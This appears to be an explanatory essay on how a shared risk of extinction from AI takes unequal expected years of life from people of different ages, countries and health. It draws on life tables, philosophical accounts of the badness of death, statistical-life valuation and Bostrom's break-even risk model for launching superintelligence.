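# Unequal stakes by age and life prospects in a shared risk of extinction from AI

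## How many years does the same risk of death take from people of different ages?

Extinction risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the probability that advanced AI causes the death of everyone alive. Discussion of it centres on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Everyone alive shares this risk equally in one sense, but people differ greatly in how much life they have left to lose.

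Suppose that a 20-year-old and an 80-year-old in the United States both face a 10% risk of extinction from AI. The 10% is an illustration, not a forecast. The philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, mentions the same figure when he describes critics who think that even a "1-in-10 chance of annihilation" would justify halting AI development indefinitely. Suppose also, as Bostrom does, that the whole risk falls on launch day, when someone first puts superintelligence to use. He grants that the real process may be gradual, but expects the main considerations to carry over. If extinction happened that day, the 20-year-old would lose about 60 years of life on average and the 80-year-old about nine.

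### Reading a life table

The figures of 60 and nine come from a life table, which shows how likely people are to die at each age and how much longer the survivors live. The newest official one for the United States is in *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026). It starts with 100,000 imaginary newborns and applies to them, at each age, the death rate of Americans that age in 2024.

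Everything in the table derives from the mortality rate, the probability of dying within a year at a given age (here always from causes other than AI). In 2024 it was 0.07% at age 20 and 4.6% at age 80, about 65 times as high. Applying these rates year by year shows that 98,950 of the 100,000 people reach their 20th birthday and 58,997 their 80th. Those who reach 20 live another 5,911,788 years in total, an average of 59.7 years each. This is their remaining life expectancy, the average number of further years that people of a given age and situation live under present conditions. At age 80 it is 9.4 years.

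The average American who reaches 80 lives past 89, even though life expectancy at birth was 79.0 years. Life expectancy at birth averages in everyone who dies in infancy, youth or middle age, and an 80-year-old has already lived past those ages. Subtracting a person's age from life expectancy at birth therefore understates the years they have left, and for an 80-year-old it gives minus one.

With remaining life expectancy in hand, the cost of a shared risk is a single multiplication:

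expected years lost = p × L(a)

Expected years lost are p × L(a), where p is the extinction risk and L(a) is remaining life expectancy at age a. At a 10% risk, a 20-year-old loses about 6 expected years (0.10 × 59.7), and an 80-year-old loses 0.94 years (0.10 × 9.4), or roughly eleven months. The table below applies the formula to the figures from Arias and colleagues at five ages.

| Age | Mortality rate per year | Remaining life expectancy (years) | Expected years lost at 10% risk |
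|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01% | 74.5 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 0.07% | 59.7 | 6.0 |
| 40 | 0.22% | 41.0 | 4.1 |
| 60 | 0.88% | 23.6 | 2.4 |
| 80 | 4.6% | 9.4 | 0.9 |

Changing the risk scales the numbers in the last column but keeps their proportions the same. At a 1% risk, the 20-year-old loses about seven months and the 80-year-old about five weeks, which is still a ratio of more than six to one.

The six-year loss in this example is an average. The 20-year-old has a 90% chance of losing nothing and a 10% chance of losing all their remaining years. The number of remaining years is also an average. About a quarter of American 80-year-olds die before 85, while one in six reaches 95.

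At 2024 death rates, a tenth of American 20-year-olds would die within about 39 years, and a tenth of 80-year-olds within little more than two. A 10% risk of extinction on a single day would therefore add as much risk of death as a 20-year-old normally faces over most of a working life, but only as much as an 80-year-old normally faces in about two years.

The calculation probably understates the gap between young and old, partly because it uses a period life table, which holds death rates at their 2024 levels. A cohort table would track people born in one year until the last of them died. Arias and colleagues point out that this would require projecting deaths far into the future even for people born as recently as 1970. If death rates keep falling, someone aged 20 has many more years in which to benefit than someone aged 80. The United Nations expects them to keep falling. Its projections,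 as reported in Marko Visic's *Life Expectancy by Country, 2026*, show world life expectancy at birth rising from 73.8 years in 2026 to 77.0 in 2050 and 81.7 in 2100.

The other is the assumption that launch happens today. Only people alive at launch face the risk, and the later it comes, the fewer of today's old people will be alive. Suppose launch comes ten years from now, still with a 10% extinction risk. About 99% of today's American 20-year-olds will still be alive, with some 50 years left to lose, but only 44% of the 80-year-olds will be, with fewer than five years left. Seen from today, the younger person's expected loss falls from 6 years to 5 and the older person's from 0.9 to 0.2, so the ratio between them rises from about six to about twenty-five.

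A pseudonymous post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk*, includes this uncertainty about dates in a simulation. People die at the rates in US actuarial tables until artificial general intelligence arrives, on a date drawn from a spread of forecasts with its midpoint in 2034. Under the author's view of the dangers, which the author calls pessimistic, an American born in 2001 has a 10% chance of dying before that date and a 35% chance of being killed by AI. People born earlier are more likely to die of something else first. The 35% depends heavily on the author's assumptions. With a later arrival and a much lower risk, the chance of dying from AI drops to between 1% and 4% for most people. The pattern by year of birth needs much less guesswork, because it follows from old people dying sooner.

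### Country and health

Age makes the largest difference to remaining years, but some other factors also make a large difference. Arias and colleagues put remaining life expectancy at age 20 in the United States at 62.1 years for women and 57.4 for men. The gap between ethnic groups is wider, with 66.3 years for Asian Americans of that age and 52.5 for American Indians and Alaska Natives. A 10% extinction risk would therefore take 1.4 more expected years from a 20-year-old in the first group than from one in the second. That difference is larger than the average 80-year-old's entire loss from the same risk.

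The differences grow further between countries. *World Population Prospects 2024*, the latest edition of the United Nations' official population estimates and projections, puts projected life expectancy at birth in 2026 at 85.1 years in Japan and 61.1 in Mali. The table compares people of the same age in those two countries.

| Age | Remaining years, Japan | Remaining years, Mali | Expected years lost at 10%, Japan | Expected years lost at 10%, Mali |
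|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80.3 | 62.0 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| 20 | 65.4 | 48.7 | 6.5 | 4.9 |
| 40 | 45.9 | 31.7 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| 60 | 27.2 | 15.8 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 80 | 11.1 | 4.8 | 1.1 | 0.5 |

A Malian aged 20 has about as many years left as a Japanese person aged 37. The gap in remaining years between the two countries narrows from 18 years at age 5 to six at age 80, but it widens in proportion to the years left. A Japanese five-year-old has about 30% more years left than a Malian five-year-old, and a Japanese 80-year-old has more than twice as many as a Malian of the same age.

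Part of the difference in life expectancy at birth comes from deaths in the first years of life. In Mali, 5.8% of newborns die before their first birthday, compared with 0.16% in Japan. A Malian child who survives that year can expect to live another 63.9 years, compared with 61.1 for a newborn. The pattern is stronger in Nigeria, which has the lowest life expectancy at birth of the 194 countries Visic ranks, at 55.0 years. Nigerians who reach 30 can expect to live to about 67.

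On this measure, a person in a poor country has less to lose from a shared catastrophe than someone of the same age in a rich country. But a poor country's population as a whole can have more to lose per person, because poor countries tend to be young. Visic's *Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries*, which compiles UN figures, gives a median age of 15.9 in Mali and 50.2 in Japan. A Malian of the median age has about 52 years left, and a Japanese person of the median age about 36. The same 10% risk therefore takes 5.2 expected years from the typical Malian and 3.6 from the typical Japanese person, although the Malian will probably die much younger. Africa as a whole is also younger than Europe, with a median age of 19.5 compared with 43.1.

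Health can matter more than age. Bostrom observes that most people alive will die within a few decades anyway, and that the elderly and the gravely ill will die much sooner. A 10% extinction risk takes 0.05 expected years, or 18 days, from a 20-year-old whose doctors expect death in about six months. It takes eleven months from the average 80-year-old, about nineteen times as much. A life table doesn't show this difference because it averages the healthy and the dying at each age. So an 80-year-old in good health can expect more than the average 9.4 years, and one with advanced heart disease can expect fewer.

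The formula also gives a year of illness the same weight as a year of good health. The World Health Organization estimates that a newborn can expect to live about 74 years, roughly 62 of them healthy, and a 60-year-old about 22 more, roughly 14 of them healthy. Counting only healthy years would cut the older person's total by a larger fraction, so the relative gap between the ages would widen somewhat.

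### Whose years are at risk worldwide

The same arithmetic works for the whole human population. Visic gives the number of people in each five-year age group in 2026, out of 8.30 billion. Multiplying each group's size by its remaining life expectancy, at the UN's world average death rates, and adding up the results gives about 372 billion years. This is the total time everyone now alive can expect to live under present conditions, and most of it belongs to young people.

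| Age group | People | Share of people | Average remaining years | Share of all remaining years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 3.90 billion | 47% | 62 | 65% |
| 30 to 59 | 3.14 billion | 38% | 35 | 30% |
| 60 and over | 1.26 billion | 15% | 14 | 5% |

A 10% risk of extinction means an expected loss of about 37 billion years of life, about 24 billion of them from people under 30. Children under 15 are 24% of the world's population and have 37% of the remaining years of life. People aged 80 and over are 2% of the population and have about 0.3% of those years.

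These shares are estimates, and their main weakness is that they use one set of death rates for the whole world. Children live disproportionately in countries where people die younger, so the calculation somewhat overstates how many years the young have left. At world average rates a five-year-old has 71 years left, but a five-year-old in Mali has 62. The error is unlikely to change the shares much. Taking a tenth off the remaining years of everyone under 30, and nothing off anyone older, lowers the under-30s' share only from 65% to 63%. Future falls in death rates would raise it again.

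Dividing 372 billion years by 8.30 billion people gives an average of about 45 years each. Bostrom uses 40, which he gets by subtracting the median age of the world's population (a little over 30) from life expectancy at birth (roughly 73) and rounding. The same shortcut gave the American 80-year-old minus one year. The error is much smaller for the world as a whole, but the shortcut still understates how many years people now alive have to lose.

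### The baseline

All the figures above measure losses against a baseline of life without advanced AI. They assume that if nobody launched superintelligence, people would go on dying at about today's rates. *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk* makes the same assumption for the years before general AI arrives, on the ground that medical progress and the dangers of nuclear and biological weapons roughly cancel out. It calls this assumption only "probably roughly correct", which seems fair.

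Bostrom objects to treating life without superintelligence as safe. He notes that some 170,000 people die every day and that technologies other than AI may bring growing dangers. The mortality rates behind L(a) already include the daily deaths, but not new dangers. An additional yearly risk from engineered pandemics, for example, would shorten everyone's remaining life expectancy. The young would lose the most because they would live under the risk longest, so the gap between the 20-year-old and the 80-year-old would shrink a little.

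A more serious limitation is that the formula counts zero years lost in the nine cases out of ten in which the launch kills nobody, as though life went on as before. Successful AI might greatly lengthen the survivors' lives, and then life without it would no longer be the obvious standard of comparison. The formula also counts only years, so it puts the 20-year-old's loss at more than six times the 80-year-old's without settling whether the younger person's death would be six times as bad.

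## Is death worse for the young than for the old?

Philosophers disagree about what makes death bad for the person who dies, and the answer determines whether death is six times as bad for a 20-year-old as for an 80-year-old, as a count of their remaining years suggests. This section is about how much each person loses, which is a separate question from whose loss should come first. For example, people who believe in fair innings, the view that everyone has a claim to a normal span of life, would favour the young for reasons beyond the size of the loss.

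### The deprivation account

A dead person feels nothing, so death can't be bad in the way that pain is. Nagel (1970), in *Death*, concluded that if death is an evil at all, it is because of the good life it takes away. Only conscious life counts, and he suggests that almost anyone would be indifferent between dying now and entering a coma now that ends in death twenty years later. Philosophers call this view the deprivation account, and Bradley (2020), in *How Bad Is Death?*, writes that it might count as the "received view". Bradley points out that on this account, how bad a death is need not depend on how well the person's life had gone until then.

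The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death can't be bad for anyone, because once it comes there is nobody left for it to be bad for. Nagel answers that many misfortunes don't depend on feeling bad. A man whose friends betray him behind his back is unfortunate even if he never finds out. Nagel also imagines an intelligent adult whom a brain injury reduces to the state of a contented infant. The man doesn't mind, and nobody pities a real infant for being in that state, but he has suffered a catastrophe because he has lost the life he could otherwise have had, and someone who dies loses that life more completely.

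The size of the loss is then the difference between two possible lives:

badness of death at age a = value of the longer life − value of the life that ends at a

If future years are all about equally good, this difference is proportional to the person's remaining life expectancy, and death is about six times as bad for a 20-year-old as for an 80-year-old. Nagel compares the writers Keats, who died in his mid-twenties, and Tolstoy, who died at 82. Keats lost more because he missed many years that Tolstoy had.

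Nagel warns against concluding that Tolstoy lost little. Although human beings have a natural lifespan of a hundred years at most, he argues that a person's future has no fixed end from their own point of view, so death at any age cuts it off. He thinks that if people normally lived for a thousand years, everyone would see death at 80 as a tragedy, and that it may already be one, just more widespread. Kuruc and Manley make a similar point in *The ethics, economics, and demographics of delaying aging*. If human beings had evolved to stay healthy for 20 years longer, and a virus then threatened to make them age on our present schedule, they would go to enormous lengths to find a cure. This is a good reason to distrust the feeling that an old person's death is merely natural, but it doesn't show that the old lose as much as the young, because a longer natural lifespan would give a 20-year-old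 more years as well.

On the simple deprivation account, death is worse the more years it takes away, so the worst time to die is immediately after coming into existence. McMahan, in *Early Death and Later Suffering* (2019), finds this hard to believe. He thinks human beings begin to exist when the fetal brain becomes capable of consciousness, probably near the 28th week of pregnancy, so the account implies that death at 28 weeks is a greater misfortune than death at 15 years. Even if lives start to count only at birth, it makes a newborn's death worse than a teenager's. McMahan notes that the Global Burden of Disease study, which has influenced how health systems allocate resources, measured deaths this way. Its assumptions imply that saving a certain number of very premature babies takes priority over saving a larger number of ten-year-olds, which he calls "a terrible mistake".

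### The time-relative interest account

McMahan's alternative, developed in his book *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), keeps the idea of deprivation but measures it differently. It starts from an argument by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which McMahan recounts in *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*. A man is dying, and his two identical brothers have lost the upper halves of their brains. A surgeon moves one half of the man's brain into each brother's body, and both patients wake up. They are two different people, so they can't both be him, and Parfit concludes that the man no longer exists. Yet he has kept most of what matters to him in survival. So people have reason to care about their own future because of the ties between their present and later minds, such as memories, beliefs, desires and character. These ties come in degrees, unlike being the same person, which is all or nothing.

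On McMahan's account, the misfortune of a death depends on how much good life the person loses and how strongly the person at the moment of death would have been connected to the later self who lived it. A newborn loses a whole life but has hardly any mental ties to the adult who would have lived it, so in McMahan's view that life is almost like someone else's. As a child's mind develops, these ties strengthen quickly, and death becomes a greater misfortune even though the child has fewer years ahead.

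The table below compares the two accounts, using the American life expectancies from the previous section. For McMahan's account, it combines his two factors in the simplest way, by multiplying them for each future year and adding up the results. The strengths of connection are invented to illustrate his account. A newborn starts with 5% of an adult's connection to the future, a five-year-old with 60%, and everyone aged 20 or over with 100%. The connection then halves with every 30 years into the future, because McMahan holds that these ties normally weaken over time.

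| Age at death | Loss on the deprivation account (years) | Loss weighted by connection (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Newborn | 79.0 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 74.5 | 21.3 |
| 20 | 59.7 | 32.4 |
| 40 | 41.0 | 26.5 |
| 60 | 23.6 | 18.2 |
| 80 | 9.4 | 8.4 |

The second column falls from birth onwards, while the third rises until around early adulthood and then falls. The weighting also reduces the ratio between a 20-year-old's loss and an 80-year-old's from more than six to just under four. A 20-year-old has only weak ties to the person they would be at 75, so the last decades they lose count for less, whereas almost all of an 80-year-old's remaining years are in the near future. If connections halved every 15 years instead, the ratio would be about 2.7.

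For a shared risk of extinction, the choice of account matters most for small children. Children under 15 have 37% of the remaining years of life of all people now alive, so on the deprivation account they bear more than a third of the loss. McMahan's account would lower that share, mainly by counting the losses of babies and toddlers as smaller.

### Objections to McMahan's account

Broome, in *The Badness of Dying Early*, shares the intuition that an infant's death is less bad than a young adult's, but finds problems in McMahan's defence of it. One is that McMahan's account can make conflicting choices reasonable for the same person at different ages. In a version of Broome's example that McMahan discusses, a woman at 95 will remember her life at 30 well but her life at 90 poorly. At 90 she will need a painful treatment to survive until 95. On this account, it is reasonable for her to refuse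 the treatment at 90, when her ties to her 95-year-old self are weak, but also reasonable for her at 30, when those ties are strong, to arrange things so that she can't refuse.

McMahan replies that the example is impossible, since any memory of being 30 that survives at 95 must also have been in her brain at 90. He also accepts that people can have reason to frustrate their own later interests. Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who signs away the estates he will inherit because he fears he will care less about the poor when he is older. Many readers find his choice rational.

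Broome's deeper complaint is that the badness of a death should follow from how good the resulting lives are. A row of numbers can represent a life, with one number for the well-being in each period. The life (1, −1, 4) has a higher total than (1, 1, 1), which has a higher total than (1), a life that ends after one period. But if the person in the first period has very weak ties to the third, the 4 counts for less than the suffering that comes before it. Dying after one period then seems better than living the life with the highest total, which makes the ranking circular.

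McMahan answers that the third comparison is about a different subject. The first two are about how good whole lives are, while the third is about what a person has an interest in at a particular time. This removes the circle, but McMahan says that his account doesn't measure how much worse a death makes the outcome. A government that wants to know which of two outcomes is better would need a further principle connecting people's interests at a particular time to the value of outcomes.

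Broome also points out that, looking back as an adult, he can see that dying as an infant would have been a great loss to him. McMahan replies that an infant who dies never becomes an adult who could look back, so the death frustrates no adult's interest in having survived. If such merely possible interests counted, they would also count against contraception. Campbell (2019) raises two further objections about newborns in *Health Care Rationing and the Badness of Death*. McMahan calls them "ingenious and powerful" in *In Defense of the Time-Relative Interest Account* but keeps his view.

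The comparison between a 20-year-old and an 80-year-old is much less controversial. The younger person loses more on both accounts, which differ only on how much more.

### Equal worth

Many people would say that every death is an equal loss, because every person has equal worth and each person who dies loses everything they had left, whether that was nine years or sixty.

A case involving only one person counts against this view. Suppose a woman of 20 knows she will otherwise live to 89. She must take a 10% risk of death once, either today or on her 80th birthday. Taking it today shortens her expected life by about seven years, and taking it at 80 shortens it by less than one. If death at 20 and death at 80 were equal losses, she would have no reason to prefer the later date. But nearly everyone in her position would choose it, and rightly so.

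Equal worth explains part of the wrong of killing that counting lost years leaves out. McMahan considers a man who can't live beyond tomorrow and will spend the day in bed. Killing him painlessly takes almost nothing from him, yet it seems seriously wrong. McMahan argues that it fails to respect him as an autonomous person with rights, which he has however little time remains. By the same reasoning, a murderer wrongs a victim of 80 as gravely as a victim of 20, although the younger victim loses more. Equal worth is therefore best understood as a claim about how people should treat one another, and it doesn't make the two losses equal.

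### Putting a value on risks to life

Governments face the same choice between lives and years when they decide how much to spend on safety. They usually use the value per statistical life, which the OECD's *Theory and methods of mortality risk valuation* derives from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $120 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $12 million to prevent an average of one death, so the value per statistical life is $12 million. Economists estimate such amounts from surveys or from behaviour, such as the extra wages workers demand for dangerous jobs.

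A government that uses one such value for everybody treats equal risks alike. Removing a 1-in-100,000 risk from an 80-year-old counts for as much as removing it from a 20-year-old. The alternative is a value per life-year, which spreads the value of a life over the years that remain. Kniesner and Viscusi, in *A Tale of the Tails* (2024), give the formula:

value per life-year = r × V / (1 − (1 + r)^−L)

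If the value per statistical life is $12 million, remaining life expectancy is 39 years and the discount rate (the yearly percentage by which later years count for less than earlier ones) is 3%, a year of life is worth about $526,000. Kniesner and Viscusi's average from labour market data is similar, at $516,000.

The table shows the values that different methods imply for the two ages, in 2022 dollars. The last row comes from Kniesner and Viscusi's reconstruction of how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 2023 valued deaths from climate change. The agency divided the value of a life by the years left at the median age, without discounting, and multiplied the result by each person's remaining years.

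| Method | Value at age 20 | Value at age 80 |
|---|---|---|
| The same value for every life | $12.0 million | $12.0 million |
| $516,000 per life-year, discounted at 3% | $14.3 million | $4.2 million |
| In proportion to remaining years | $18.6 million | $2.8 million |

The bottom row, which is close to the simple deprivation account, has a ratio of between six and seven to one. Discounting cuts the ratio to about 3.4 because it gives less weight to the distant years that only the young stand to lose, much as McMahan's weakening ties do. These values all come from small risks, though. Scaled up, they imply that avoiding a 10% risk of extinction would be worth $1.2 million to each person, which is more than most people could pay.

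### The dispute of 2003

An attempt to assign a lower value to older people's lives caused a political fight in the United States in 2003. When the EPA assessed Clear Skies, the Bush administration's proposal to change air pollution rules, its analysts supplemented the usual calculation with one that used a lower value for older people. Seelye and Tierney (2003), in *E.P.A. Drops Age-Based Cost Studies*, reported values of $3.7 million for a person under 70 and $2.3 million for an older person, a cut of 37%. Kniesner and Viscusi put the threshold at 65. They also criticise the source of the discount, a British survey that gave a range of estimates, some not statistically significant.

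The discount mattered because air pollution mostly kills the old. In its estimate for long-term exposure, the agency found that the policy would prevent 7,900 deaths a year, 6,000 of them among people aged 65 and over. The lower value cut the benefit of saving these older people from $36.6 billion to $23.1 billion, and the total benefit by 28%. Environmental groups called it the "senior death discount" and accused the administration of using it to justify weaker rules. Protesters at a hearing in Los Angeles wore stickers reading "Senior Discount, 37% Off", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Placing Lower Value on Senior Lives Stirs Anger*.

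John Graham, the White House official who had championed the method, wanted policymakers to see both the number of lives saved and the number of years. He argued that counting years distinguishes a rule that gives old people five or ten more years from one that gives them a single year. He also told the Los Angeles Times that recent rules had valued each year of life at $172,000 for people under 65 and $273,000 for those over 65, so older people's lives were valued more per year even where they were valued less in total. On 7 May 2003, EPA head Christie Whitman announced that the agency had stopped using the discount. She said the agency had never based a decision on it and never would.

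The agency's 37% cut, which provoked this controversy, was smaller than a cut in proportion to remaining years would have been. An average 80-year-old has 77% fewer years left than a 40-year-old.

American agencies have mostly kept to one value for all ages since then. The US Department of Transportation currently values a life at $14.2 million in analyses with a 2025 base year. The EPA's 2023 climate calculation was one exception. Another was guidance that the Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted in 2024, which valued the life of anyone under 18 at twice an adult's. The commission withdrew the guidance in February 2026, saying that the evidence was weak and that the agency could appear to be inflating benefits to support the rules it wanted (Consumer Product Safety Commission, 2026).

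The question of age does not currently arise for the kind of rule that caused the 2003 dispute, because in January 2026 the EPA stopped putting any money value on the deaths and illnesses that its limits on fine particles and ozone prevent (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health*, 2026). The agency says the estimates are too uncertain, but its administrator, Lee Zeldin, told critics that it would still consider lives saved, ABC News (2026) reported. Viscusi, whose work helped establish the government's method, told Newsday that a value of zero for expected lives saved was "unprecedented".

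### What people will pay at different ages

In the American wage data that Kniesner and Viscusi use, the value per statistical life, which reflects how much people would pay to avoid a given risk of death, rises from $6.1 million at age 18 to $14.3 million at 46, then falls to $9.4 million at 62. If people judged their own deaths by the years they would lose, it should fall steadily with age. The value per life-year peaks later, at 54, and is higher at 62 than at 39.

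Wage data can't show much about how retired people value reductions in their risk of death, so researchers use surveys. Krupnick (2007), in *Mortality-Risk Valuation and Age*, reviewed 36 studies and found them split on whether older people would pay less for such reductions. The size of the decline varied widely among the studies that found one. One Health Trust's (2010) summary of survey research reports only weak support for a decline, and only after age 70. People with chronic heart or lung disease or cancer would pay at least as much as healthy people, even though many have fewer years ahead. In one survey that Kniesner and Viscusi cite, the value of a statistical life stays between $6 million and $10 million from age 23 to 75, with a peak at 66, then drops to $4.9 million at 85 and $2.3 million at 92.

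These figures are evidence against the claim that old people care little about staying alive, but they are a poor guide to how bad death is, because what people will pay depends on how much money they have. The values in the wage data rise and fall with age much as income does over a career, and few people would conclude from them that death is less than half as bad at 18 as at 46. Old people with savings and few years left to spend them may also give up money more easily. Researchers can't ask small children, so they ask the parents. Some studies find that parents would pay about twice as much to protect a child as to protect themselves, and others find no difference. The parents' answers reflect what the child's life is worth to them as well as to the child.

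### What extinction adds

Everything so far treats extinction as many ordinary deaths at once. But extinction would also end what normally continues after an 80-year-old dies: her grandchildren's lives, her former students' work, and the chance that someone will finish the book she left half written.

Nagel's argument gives a reason to count the destruction of everything an old woman worked for as a loss to her, even though she wouldn't be there to see it. He holds that a person's good and bad fortune can extend beyond their life, so that breaking a promise to a dying man injures the man himself. McMahan likewise allows that death can do more than deprive a person of future goods, because it can also affect the meaning and value of the life before it. Someone who thinks that nothing after their death can be good or bad for them will reject this extra loss, and someone with no strong attachment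 to anything that would outlast them may reject it too.

For those who accept that extinction also takes away everything they would have left behind, this extra loss doesn't shrink with the years they have left. It may be larger for an 80-year-old with a family and a life's work than for a 20-year-old who is just starting out. Suppose both consider it as bad as losing another five years of life. The 20-year-old's total loss from extinction is then equivalent to 64.7 years and the 80-year-old's to 14.4, so the ratio falls from more than six to about 4.5. If both consider it as bad as losing another 20 years, the ratio is 2.7.

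## Why might older people gain from faster AI development?

Expected years lost measure only what extinction would take away. An AI launch that went well might give people far more life than they can expect now, especially if it led to life extension (medicine that slows or reverses ageing). An 80-year-old has only about nine years to lose, and may well die before such medicine exists if development is slow. Bostrom gives a detailed version of this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

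He argues from a person-affecting view, which judges a choice by how it affects existing people, not by whether it creates more people. In *Future Suffering and the Non Identity Problem*, Pummer imagines a button that would create a woman called Eve, who would live for 60 happy years without making anyone else worse off. If nobody presses it, Eve never exists and can't complain of having missed a happy life, so on the person-affecting view nobody has a duty to press it. The view doesn't ignore possible people altogether, though, because somebody created for a life of misery would exist and could complain.

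The rival impersonal view also counts the good lives that people might lead in the future, including people who will exist only if humanity survives. Bostrom leaves that view for later work, but taking it into account completely changes the answer.

### The surgery comparison

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", because ageing and disease will kill the people now alive anyway. Other critics have likened AI development to Russian roulette, but Bostrom thinks risky surgery is a better comparison.

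A patient with advanced heart disease can expect to live several more months without an operation. Her risk of dying on any one day is small, but it adds up. Bypass surgery carries a much higher risk of death on the day of the operation, but if she survives, she will have many more years in better health. Whether she should have the surgery depends on how those risks compare, how much longer and better her life would become, how much she cares about distant years, and whether a more skilful surgeon might soon be available.

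The comparison suits an 80-year-old better than a 20-year-old. A 20-year-old is more like a healthy woman whose doctors offer her a dangerous operation today for a disease that will probably kill her in 60 years. She might still accept if the operation could give her centuries of life, but she has no need to hurry.

Another difference is that the heart patient decides for herself, whereas a launch would affect everyone at once. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent, and argues that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom told another critic that one can work out what a choice would do to people without settling who ought to make it. That seems right, but then his calculations can show at most that a launch would be good for someone, not that anyone may impose it on them.

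### Launch or never

The simplest model in the paper allows only two choices, launching superintelligence today or never launching it. Without a launch, people have an average of 40 years left. After a successful launch they have 1,400. If the launch fails, everyone dies that day. With an extinction risk of p, launching therefore gives people an average of (1 − p) × 1,400 years, and it raises their life expectancy if

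(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40, which means p < 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400 = 97.1%

This threshold is the break-even risk, the extinction risk at which launching neither raises nor lowers a person's expected years of life.

The figure of 1,400 years is based on the death rates of young adults. In developed countries, healthy people in their early twenties have a 0.05% to 0.08% risk of dying each year. Bostrom supposes that rejuvenation medicine would bring people of every age to about that level of risk and keep them there. If the yearly risk stays constant, the average time until death is one divided by the risk, just as someone rolling a die waits an average of six rolls for a six. At a yearly risk of 0.07%, or 0.0007, the average is 1,429 years, which he rounds to 1,400.

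People in this scenario would still die, but not of old age. About a tenth would die within 150 years and half within 970, and more than a third would live beyond 1,400. Bostrom calls these estimates conservative because superintelligence might also prevent many accidents, infections and suicides, and because he leaves out more radical possibilities such as copying minds into computers. They are conservative only if the medicine works and reaches people who are already old, which is uncertain.

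A successful launch might also make life better. To include this, he gives each year a quality weight, q₀ for life without a launch and q₁ for life after a successful one:

break-even risk = 1 − (q₀ × years without launch) ÷ (q₁ × years after a successful launch)

The table shows the results for someone with 40 years left. The lower row covers a much more modest success that adds only 20 years.

| Years after a successful launch | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
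|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

Doubling the quality of life after launch has the same effect as doubling its length. It barely changes the break-even risk when that life would last 1,400 years, but doubles it when success adds only 20 years. So if life becomes far better, much of the case for launching can hold even without dramatic life extension, though it is hard to say what "ten times as good" would mean for someone whose life is already going well.

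The 97% figure has attracted a lot of criticism. Bostrom replies that the model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy up to that level of risk under its assumptions, and that he isn't calling the risk acceptable. He stresses that the model ignores many things that matter, including how gains and losses fall on different people. He also regards the person-affecting view as one part of a more plausible mixed view, rather than the whole truth about ethics, and thinks it is worth finding out what that part implies.

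His caution is justified, because if we count only expected years, a 97% chance that everyone dies looks the same as a policy certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept such a policy, even if the average were slightly higher.

### Break-even risk by age

The 40 years in the model are an average over everyone alive. Using the years that people of a particular age have left gives a separate result for each age:

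break-even risk = 1 − (years without launch ÷ years after a successful launch)

In whole years, an American 20-year-old has about 60 years left and an 80-year-old about nine. If success gives both of them 1,400 years, their break-even risks are almost the same:

- Age 20: 1 − 60 ÷ 1,400 = 1 − 0.043 = 96%
- Age 80: 1 − 9 ÷ 1,400 = 1 − 0.006 = 99%

If success adds only 20 years to each life, they are far apart:

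- Age 20: 1 − 60 ÷ 80 = 1 − 0.75 = 25%
- Age 80: 1 − 9 ÷ 29 = 1 − 0.31 = 69%

The 20-year-old and the 80-year-old nearly agree in the first case because the medicine would give both the same future, and what they have now is a tiny fraction of it. The 20-year-old benefits if the chance of surviving the launch is at least 4.3%, and the 80-year-old if it is at least 0.6%. The younger person needs a chance almost seven times as high, but both thresholds are so low that nearly any launch would meet them.

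A gain of 20 years would lengthen a 20-year-old's expected future by only a third but more than triple an 80-year-old's. If launching the AI carried a 50% risk of extinction, it would cut the 20-year-old's expected remaining years from 60 to 40 and raise the 80-year-old's from nine to 14.5. At any risk between 25% and 69%, the 80-year-old would gain expected years from the launch and the 20-year-old would lose them.

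### Counting later years for less

The interests of older and younger people also diverge if people care less about the distant future. Bostrom tests discount rates of 1.5%, 3% and 5% a year. These rates reflect only a preference for earlier years over later ones. They exclude the chance of dying before the later years because the mortality rates already include it, and discounting for it again would count it twice.

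At 3%, a year of life ten years from now counts for 74% of a year today, a year half a century away for 22%, and a year a century away for 5%. The value of a fixed number of years T is

discounted years = (1 − e^(−0.03 × T)) ÷ 0.03

By this formula, the 20-year-old's 60 years are worth 27.8 present years, and the 80-year-old's nine years are worth 7.9. Even an endless life would be worth only 33.3. A life that lasts 1,400 years on average, with a small constant risk of death, is worth 32.6. The break-even risks are then:

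- Age 20: 1 − 27.8 ÷ 32.6 = 15%
- Age 80: 1 − 7.9 ÷ 32.6 = 76%

Even without superintelligence, a 20-year-old can expect about 85% of the value of a 1,400-year life, because the centuries that superintelligence would add are too far away to count for much. An 80-year-old can expect only about a quarter of that value. Most of what they would gain from superintelligence lies in the next few decades, which the 20-year-old can expect to live through anyway.

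The table adds two ages in between, with 41 and 24 years left.

| Age | Success gives 1,400 years | Success adds 20 years | Success gives 1,400 years, discounted at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 96% | 25% | 15% |
| 40 | 97% | 33% | 28% |
| 60 | 98% | 45% | 47% |
| 80 | 99% | 69% | 76% |

The result for the young depends heavily on the discount rate. At 1.5%, the break-even risks are 38% for the 20-year-old and 87% for the 80-year-old. At 5%, they fall to 4% and 63%, so a 10% extinction risk would not be worth taking for the 20-year-old, even for a chance at 1,400 years of life.

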